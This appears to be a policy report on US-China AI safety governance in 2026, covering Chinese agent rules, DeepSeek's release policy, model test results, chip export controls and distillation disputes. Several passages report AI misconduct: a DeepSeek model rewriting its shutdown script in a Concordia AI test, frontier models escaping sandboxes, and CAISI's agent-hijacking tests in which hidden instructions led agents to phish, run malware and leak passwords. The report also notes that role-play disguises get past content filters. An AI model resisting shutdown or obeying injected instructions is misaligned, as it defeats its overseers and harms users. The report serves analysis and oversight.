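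The rules on agents are more promising. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents, as described in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and to leave the final decision to users. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and attack real systems. American companies had reported such accidents during the summer.

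Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world. It could be stronger evidence than any of the other texts that China's government acts on its warnings, because companies would have to follow it whether or not they shared the concern. The standard would respond directly to the shutdown cases in version 3.0 if it required a tested shutdown mechanism that the agent cannot alter, but it would change little if it only asked companies to have "appropriate" controls.

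OhmyNews compares the approach to agents in version 3.0 to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent an identity and as few permissions as possible, has a person approve risky actions, and cancels the agent's passwords when retiring it. China already has a standard on agent identity, but its GB/Z prefix marks it as guidance.

In May 2026 more than 350 people from over 200 organisations met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards on AI safety, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). In September Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China urgently needed regular, professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published by China National Radio's website 央广网, reports his remarks and describes the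 intended system, in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

The largest gap in the binding rules is their scope. Until now they have mainly covered online services for the public in China, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). A company that published a model's weights on a foreign platform could treat the model as a research tool. The rules would also do little about an agent that escaped from a company's laboratory before release, which is how the American accidents of 2026 happened.

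### Political control in the same rules

Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes the political side of China's AI rules. The 2023 measures require AI services to reflect "socialist core values" and to refuse to produce content that subverts state power. Before launching a public product, a developer must register it with the CAC, hand over documentation and pass a security assessment. The authorities can also demand access to training data and model parameters.

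A Chinese company's "safety" results can therefore include how well a model censors political content, which a foreign reader may not expect. In 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek's R1 model, without DeepSeek's involvement, and called it DeepSeek-R1-Safe. The new model is meant to avoid toxic speech, incitement to crime and "politically sensitive content" (Jackson's *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (2025)). Huawei said it blocked nearly 100% of politically sensitive content in ordinary conversation, but only around 40% when users disguised their requests with role-play or code (Business Today's *DeepSeek R1 Safe AI model launched by Huawei with focus on safety* (2025)). The same weakness would be far more dangerous in a filter meant to block advice on making a virus.

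Remler concludes that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" but an instrument of political control. This is mostly right about the binding rules of 2023. But he cites only two items from version 2.0 of the framework, challenges to the social order and supply-chain safety, and leaves out its passages on weapons and loss of control. Version 3.0, which came out three months after his report, fits his conclusion even less well. It includes threats to state ideology and "cognitive warfare", but it also covers models that disable their own shutdown scripts, a risk that has nothing to do with censorship.

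The political rules have also created procedures that regulators could use for other purposes. Chinese companies already register products, keep records for inspectors and run standard sets of test questions before launch. Adding questions about biological weapons to those tests would be much easier than building a testing system from nothing. For now, companies will spend more on political tests than on tests for loss of control, because a company can lose its licence to operate if it fails the former but probably faces no penalty if it skips the latter.

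### What companies have promised and done

The pledge that seventeen Chinese companies made in December 2024 resembles the one that sixteen mostly Western companies made at the Seoul summit, and neither is binding. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that both groups promised to look for severe threats through red-teaming, to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security.

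The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI then set out a more exact method in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its users assess a threat by considering where a company deploys the model, who might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. A "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" gives early warning of a scenario that could lead to it. A company can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring, but a model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In February, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported the laboratory's latest risk assessment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

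Chinese companies did considerably more on AI safety in 2026 than in earlier years. The best-known case is Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced hacking abilities, according to Actualno. AI Safety in China reports that Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi and that ByteDance set up a new safety department.

Delaying a model's release gives software makers time to use it to find and repair flaws before criminals get it. The model is just as dangerous after the delay, as Epoch AI found when GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox. Reducing a model's dangerous abilities affects every copy, but skilled users can often restore those abilities with further training at modest cost. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) mentions research in which people with a limited computing budget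 made open models better at harmful biological or hacking tasks.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it will release a model's weights. The company had become known for giving its models away, and in July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that even the most powerful ones would be open (АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*).

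The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will assign a model one of three levels in each area, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026):

- **L1.** The model is less capable than the best open-weight model available. DeepSeek may offer it online and publish the weights.
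- **L2.** The model equals or beats the best open-weight model but is behind the global frontier. DeepSeek must compare its risks with the red lines, add strict safeguards and give explicit approval. Before publishing the weights it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release.
- **L3.** The model equals or beats the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show that the remaining risk is well short of the red lines, and puts this on record internally.

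Approval for online use does not count as approval for download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the red lines draw on categories in the latest version of the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. This is a rare case where an idea can be traced from Chinese safety researchers to a leading company's release rules.

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is better at hacking than any other open model, though not as good as the best American ones, and is unremarkable in biology. It would be L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology, so DeepSeek would have to do the extra analysis and tests. If Moonshot published a model a month later that was even better at hacking, DeepSeek's next model could have the same hacking ability as its last one and count as L1, so DeepSeek could publish it without those steps.

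The argument for this is reasonable, since releasing another model does little extra harm if criminals can already download one with the same ability. But if several companies reason this way, each release lowers the requirements for the next, and there is no fixed level of danger at which they would stop. The L3 threshold also rises as American models improve, so a Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld in the spring, could drop from L3 to L2 while remaining just as dangerous to a hospital. Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months, so L3 would rarely apply to them today.

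DeepSeek will also judge itself. It has set up an ethics committee of at least seven members, which may include outsiders, and will review the policy at least once a year (Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*). DeepSeek has not yet given anything up under the policy, since it has not said that it will withhold any particular model. How it handles its first L2 model will better show how seriously it takes the policy.

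### Disclosure in China and the United States

Chinese companies publish much less about safety than their American rivals. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released over several years, and found published safety test results for about 31 of them (3.6%) (Actualno). The share would probably be higher for flagship models alone, because companies tend to release each model in many sizes and variants. Still, the finding fits earlier reporting. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a source in 2025 who said DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks. Unlike American companies, DeepSeek did not publish the results.

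When a company publishes no test results, a foreign government cannot tell whether the company tested and found nothing, tested and found something alarming, or never tested. DeepSeek's new policy only partly fixes this, because the company can keep its proof of a safety margin in its own files.

Open weights make up for some of the secrecy. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and test it without the developer's permission and without relying on its claims. The Wire China considers this a rare advantage for an international agreement, since each government could check the other's open models. American developers of closed models publish more, but outsiders largely have to trust what they publish or rely on testers to whom the companies give access. Foreigners can therefore learn a good deal about an open Chinese model after its release, but very little about what its developer knew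 beforehand.

### What the tests found

The state research institute CAICT is the closest thing China has to a government tester, since the China AI Safety and Development Association does no testing itself. In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models that write code, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It graded two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI. CAICT also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

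These results are unflattering for national champions, and the institute deserves credit for publishing them. But it withheld most of the model names, so customers cannot avoid the worst ones. Some of its other findings are hard to interpret. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model gave harmful answers 200% more often under attack, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found "sensitive" material in 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning and called this a content security risk.

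CAICT, the think tank that ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority in 2025, runs tests that reflect its priorities. For 2026 it invited companies to register for tests of coding models, AI smartphones, development platforms and agents, with certificates for participants. The tests are voluntary, so companies with the most to hide can opt out.

Concordia AI pays more attention to loss of control. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it runs as an independent project, reported for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after Concordia AI launched version 2.0, the platform's risk indices rose severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold (AI Safety in China). Some of that rise may come from the new version rather than the models.

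In late November Concordia AI reported a test of whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with its own shutdown. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. The higher figure applies to open weights, because people who download the model do not get the filters. A model that puts finishing a task above everything else might do the same thing, so the test does not establish that the model was trying to survive. Either way, a person trying to stop it would face the same problem. DeepSeek published its release policy about a week later, but the policy must have taken longer than that to write, so the test probably did not cause it.

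### The "12 times" figure

The most quoted American result is that agents built on DeepSeek models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. Remler repeats it in the summary of his CNAS report, but it comes from an evaluation published in September 2025 by CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

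The test concerned "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides an instruction in material an agent handles during an ordinary task, such as an email it has been asked to sort. A secure agent ignores the instruction. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. The figure of 12 is an average comparing R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models CAISI tested, with American frontier models.

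A ratio alone does not show how great the danger is, because 6% is 12 times 0.5% and 60% is 12 times 5%. The models were also not perfectly matched, since the comparison group included GPT-5, which OpenAI released a little over two months after DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025. When CNAS repeated the figure in the present tense in June 2026, R1-0528 was a year old and DeepSeek had already released V4. The result is good evidence that DeepSeek had neglected an important kind of security in 2025, but it should not be used to describe Chinese models in general or DeepSeek's current ones.

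| Test | Who ran or paid for it | Models | How comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, July 2025 | State-affiliated Chinese institute | 15 Chinese coding models | No American models; most results anonymous |
| CAISI, September 2025 | US Commerce Department | 3 DeepSeek, 4 American | Different ages; most of the American models closed |
| Remler, June 2026 | CNAS, with money from Coefficient Giving | Models from 7 Chinese developers | Main hijacking figure comes from CAISI |
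| Concordia AI, November 2026 | Concordia AI | A DeepSeek model with and without filters | Compares two set-ups, not two countries |

Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, also supports a good deal of research on AI risk. CNAS says that its donors do not influence its conclusions. The Commerce Department has a more direct interest because it runs the export controls against China. These interests do not make the numbers wrong, and anyone can use the published weights to repeat the DeepSeek half of CAISI's test.

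A later comparison had a similar result. In 2026, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind them on safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Remler also complains that by June the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. If both sides tested models faster, comparisons of Chinese and American models would rely much less on old figures.

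### Should China give away its best models?

For Chinese companies, the case for open weights has been mostly economic. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe openness as a response to the shortage of computing power that, in the view of leading Chinese founders, leaves them about two years behind the United States. Free models also spread abroad. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped to fund, turned out to run on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's national model uses Alibaba's Qwen (*Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Homeland Security News Wire). DeepSeek also argues that openness helps safety because outsiders can inspect an open model's behaviour.

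The case against open release is that nobody can recall a dangerous model, and Chinese hospitals and power companies are as exposed to such a model as foreign ones. This worry was theoretical for a long time. In August 2026, Graham Webster inferred from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials had not considered any of them an unacceptable risk (Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted in July that Chinese models would become truly dangerous within about six months and that Beijing would then face much the same incentives as Washington. It also cited a Reuters report that officials were already considering restrictions on advanced models.

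Different parts of the Chinese government do not seem to agree on open source. Xi has encouraged it without conditions, according to Homeland Security News Wire, while the planning agency has tied it to compliance systems and the standards committee has begun drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open models. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards three tiers, in which companies could freely publish basic models, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

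If Beijing adopts such a system, foreign observers should look closely at what the reviewers test. Thresholds for hacking and biology would be strong evidence of concern about misuse. If reviewers instead hold back whichever models are most capable, the aim could just as well be to keep an advantage at home or to make foreign users more dependent on China. The tier for models kept in China is especially ambiguous, because those models can still be misused there.

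None of this means that China supports slowing AI development. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Her view is consistent with the domestic rules, under which companies are asked to control and test their models but not to stop improving them. American negotiators are therefore more likely to get an agreement on how companies test and release models than on how fast they develop them.

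Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open weights. *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, an episode of the Trivium China Podcast, draws a comparison with COVID-19 and predicts that China would close itself off rather than share what had happened. This would undermine the incident channel when it would be most useful. If China restricted open models after an accident, everyone could be somewhat safer, but American hospitals could still be left without the warning they needed.

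## Disputes over chips, model copying and motives

The United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies can use and accuses several of those companies of copying American models. Beijing sees both as attempts to hold China back. So far these disputes have overshadowed the AI talks without stopping them. They damage trust more than they disrupt the talks, because people in each capital suspect the other side of talking about safety to gain an advantage.

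### Chip controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then, the US government has loosened its controls about as often as it has tightened them. The later entries below come from Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025), BIS (2025), BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

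| Date | American measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule": licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for some allies | BIS never enforced it and withdrew it in November 2026 |
| May 2025 | Guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere broke American rules | BIS reworded it within days as a warning about risks |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule extending controls to affiliates of listed companies | The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it |
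| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China, instead of presumed refusal | Nvidia had delivered no H200 chips by late May |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | The rule took effect on 19 November |

The January 2026 change opened the way for the H200, an older Nvidia chip that is still better than most Chinese ones. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Reuters report, from Trump's visit to Beijing in May, that Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. The rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States for testing, and the US government took a share of the revenue. Trump said China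 had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The paper attributes the lack of approval to the American terms, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering and backdoors. Both explanations are plausible, since the terms would have given a government that wanted to protect its own chipmakers a convenient reason to refuse.

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. The November 2026 rule closed this gap. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia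 H100s and also applies to Russian companies.

Suppose a data centre in Norway already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese AI company. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) sets out a 90-day deadline for getting a licence, so the operator has until mid-February 2027. An operator renting out 700 would not need a licence. Splitting the 800 between two buildings would not remove the requirement if the buildings shared the work, as they would have to do to train one large model across both.

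BIS also extended its licensing requirement to all advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, because it considers smuggling from those countries likely. Brazil and Indonesia are members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, where China can now cite them as victims of the restrictions it has complained about since 2023.

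The rule could limit China's access to advanced computing power. Before it came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports these estimates and adds that the rule's effect depends largely on enforcement.

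### China's controls on minerals and technology

China's best means of retaliation is its supply of critical minerals, which American factories need for magnets, chips and weapons. According to The Business Times, the trade truce has rested on a tacit bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and Beijing would keep exporting the minerals. Each side thinks the other has broken it. American officials complain that too few rare-earth magnets arrive, and too slowly, while Chinese officials say the November chip rule violates what the two presidents agreed.

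After the 2025 truce, China suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026 and that new controls on rare earths would probably end the truce. Because trade negotiators run the AI dialogue, a dispute over rare earths could also lead to the cancellation of a meeting about AI accidents.

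China also restricts exports of AI technology. In August 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos on TikTok, to its list of technologies that need an export licence. It has not applied such limits to the weights of its leading language models, which anyone abroad can download. If China restricts exports of its most sensitive models, the United States would no longer be the only country to treat a model as a controlled export.

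### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and uses the answers to train a cheaper "student". The developer doesn't need the teacher's code or weights, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Companies routinely distill their own models, but American officials object to Chinese companies secretly distilling other companies' models.

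The accusations became more specific during 2026. In spring, a White House memorandum described "industrial-scale campaigns", mostly based in China. In July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A White House official also said that Moonshot had illegally obtained Nvidia chips and used them remotely through Thailand (The Straits Times, 2026, *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*).

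On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, among others. Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies said companies sent requests by several routes to get access they were not allowed, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for developer teams to share. The agencies added that the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

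China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models. It accuses Washington of using security agencies to protect private companies' profits and objects to the "broad geographical restrictions" in American user agreements. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* says the advisory contained no evidence.

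The charge of a double standard is weaker than it sounds. Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to use, so an American company that learns from them usually has no need to hide its identity. Anthropic says the operations against its own models can involve fake accounts and stolen payment cards. But Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China, so a Chinese laboratory often has no legitimate way to use their models, even for a safety test. The ministry's objection about evidence is also reasonable, because a description of how companies distil models does not prove how much any one Chinese model gained from distillation.

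In July, Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) reported that American threats to sanction Chinese developers could wreck the planned dialogue. The dialogue survived, and less than three weeks after the advisory the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. Even in its angry statement, the Commerce Ministry had repeated that China was willing to talk. The dispute could do more harm if the dialogue moves on to model testing, as Bessent hopes. To check the other side's tests, each government's experts would need to send the other's models large numbers of difficult questions, which to the developer would look very much like distillation.

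### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of approved users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

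The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls on Fable 5 had been relaxed too. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

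Anthropic already restricted access in China, so the order mainly hurt customers elsewhere. Those direct losses probably mattered less than showing customers in countries such as Brazil and France that Washington could switch off an American model overnight, which is a good argument for using Chinese open-weight models instead. The order was also costly for a leading American company, so it is fair evidence that the administration takes misuse seriously. But because it singled out foreigners, it also fits the Chinese view that Washington uses safety to keep technology to itself.

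The suspension is also relevant to the accusation against Moonshot, because by the time Kratsios spoke, ordinary customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only a few days in June and about three weeks in July. That was long enough to collect a great many answers from the model, but probably too short for those answers to explain most of what Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do.

### Chips for safety

Under the "chips for safety" proposal, the United States would ease its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese commitments on AI safety. Chinese officials have asked for chips since the Geneva meeting in 2024, and the Fudan authors call them the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". Customs officers can count chip shipments, which makes them easier to verify than promises to cooperate.

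Another argument for a deal now is that a US concession on chip controls could be worth little to China in three years. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites analysts who think China's AI industry could overcome its shortage of computing power in 24 to 36 months. Harding concludes that the United States should keep its controls and use the time to prepare, but the estimate can equally support making a deal before the concession loses its value.

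Most American specialists still reject the trade. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that both countries now have their own reasons to manage extreme risks. Singer points out that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed tests for such risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his company's. If China would test its models anyway, the United States doesn't need to offer anything in return. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire objects that under the trade, Washington would have to hope that China kept its word and did not use its stronger AI against the United States.

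The bargain would also be easier for China to back out of, because it could quickly drop its safety commitments and keep chips that work for years. Delivering the chips in batches, each after an inspection of Chinese testing, would reduce this problem but not remove it, since China would keep the earlier batches.

The H200 episode suggests that the deal is further off than its supporters or critics assume. Washington offered the chips without asking for any promise about AI safety, and China did not take them. Beijing would presumably want better chips on easier terms. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. If he expects to sell them for money eventually, China has less reason to make safety promises to get them.

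### Whether pressure helps or hurts

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing will not negotiate in good faith until it has to. Before the May summit, he estimated the American lead at eight months. He argues that China believes it can close such a gap, so it will not accept limits that get in the way. McGuire would close every loophole in the chip controls and let the lead grow to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would keep its promises because it would worry that the United States would catch it cheating and retaliate. In the meantime, he would hold a narrow dialogue on safety, with export controls off the agenda.

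His best evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation complained about chips. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" and think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. The controls also affect AI computing power, which matters. McGuire expects China to produce about 2% as much of it this year as American companies have.

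The weak point in the argument is that a two-year lead would give the United States even less reason to accept restraint. McGuire expects China to accept an agreement because it would restrain American AI at least a little, but Trump, who thinks the lead is already a year or more, has said he will not slow down. Pressure might therefore make China willing to accept an agreement that the United States rejects.

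Chinese scholars argue that pressure destroys the trust that talks depend on. The Fudan authors write that China wants dialogue on AI safety but is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" instead of fair market access, or to build important computing systems on supplies that Washington can cut off. They also think the controls are helping Chinese industry. Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025.

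The timing of American measures is their strongest evidence. In May 2025 the two governments reached a trade agreement in Geneva, and the United States issued guidance against Huawei's chips at almost the same time. China's Commerce Ministry said the guidance "seriously undermined" the agreement. In November 2026 the data-centre rule appeared three days before Xi was to host Trump. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* quotes the ministry making much the same complaint. This timing gives Chinese officials reason to doubt that an American promise on AI would last.

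Even so, the talks have survived more pressure than one would expect from this argument. Days after the November rule, the presidents met in Shenzhen, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. CNA noted that the account did not mention chips.

McGuire could take this as support, but Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, thinks officials in Beijing blame the new controls on divisions in Trump's administration and see Trump as their "best option". In her view, Xi stayed calm because he hoped Trump would restrain his officials, and he might react differently if he lost that hope. Pressure has so far neither ended the talks nor produced a Chinese concession on safety, and the November rule is too new to show whether it will do either. McGuire will be proved right if the American lead grows well beyond a year and Beijing then offers limits on its own models.

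### Proposals to slow down

In mid-September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. In an essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also asked the United States and its partners to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that they could slow down safely. The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees the idea of a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

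That reading is understandable given what Amodei wrote. A slowdown that keeps today's gap in place would suit the leaders, and Amodei's company is one of them. Chen Xia, the Chinese columnist, made a broader version of the charge in July. According to Asia Times, Chen wrote that Washington was using the talks to push through global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. Neither reply addresses whether the danger is real, and a warning can be correct even if it serves the interests of the company that gives it.

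Chinese opinion also varied. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote in a research paper shared with CBS News that catastrophic risks from AI were "growing by the day". Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing the same week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, but he did not call for slower development.

Many American politicians suspect the reverse, that safety is a way for China to slow the United States. Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that only China was happy about. House Speaker Mike Johnson said hurried regulation would make the United States lose the race. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, said China had "already rejected" a slowdown and added, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*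 (2026).

Sacks's remark is hard to reconcile with Trump's. If China planned to slow its rival through a joint agreement, it should have welcomed the proposal, but it publicly rejected it. Trump may still be right that Beijing would welcome a slowdown that applied only to American companies, though China has not asked for one in anything it has published. There is better evidence for McGuire's suspicion that China uses safety talks to get chips, since Chinese officials have openly asked for them.

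### Politics at home

The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections is unlikely to loosen chip controls. Members of both parties support a bill against Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced another, the MATCH Act, which would align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has attacked the administration for doing too little. Some House Democrats also want quick legislation on AI safeguards. The new Congress may therefore be more open to a safety agreement than the old one was, but it may also make it harder for Trump to offer chips in exchange.

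Chen predicted in July that Washington's policy of containment would become more obvious after the midterms. The data-centre rule came out 13 days after the vote. The timing does not prove Chen's theory, because Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of controls on China, had just resigned as head of Nvidia, and an argument inside the administration had reached a critical point.

The argument was between Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bessent said in November that several agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a list of companies suspected of smuggling American technology to China, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). He complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act. When the new rule appeared, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Trump defended Lutnick,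 and when reporters asked about the split, he answered, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there".

Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue for the United States, also pushed through the measure that angered China most. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, who attributes the rule partly to "departmental power struggles". Bessent's double role may help, since he can speak with authority about both subjects. But McGuire would like to keep export controls out of the dialogue, and the double role makes that harder because He Lifeng will be talking to the person responsible for them.

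China has its own divisions, though outsiders see less of them. American controls hurt Chinese companies that need chips but help those that make them. The day after the November rule, shares in the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by more than 6%, while shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Officials who want strong models soon would therefore gain from a "chips for safety" deal, while those who want independence from American suppliers might prefer that it failed.

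In September the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over distillation, while the Foreign Ministry rejected the accusations but called for more cooperation. This may reflect the ministries' different jobs more than a disagreement. The internet regulator, which would probably have to enforce any promise about testing models, does not lead the talks. If He Lifeng made such a promise in exchange for chips, he would still need the regulator to carry it out and the planners to let Chinese companies buy the chips.

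## When rivals can agree: game theory and verification

Sacks objects that the United States can neither trust China nor verify its promises. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test this objection. It shows how much trust two rivals need to agree and how far verification can replace that trust.

### A two-player game

Two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs for one country, and the other country faces the same ones.

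| Its own choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in one version, 5 in another | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 3, a country that is sure the other will hold back prefers to hold back too, because joint restraint is worth 4. A country that is sure the other will race prefers to race, because a joint race is worth 1 and restraint alone is worth 0. Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

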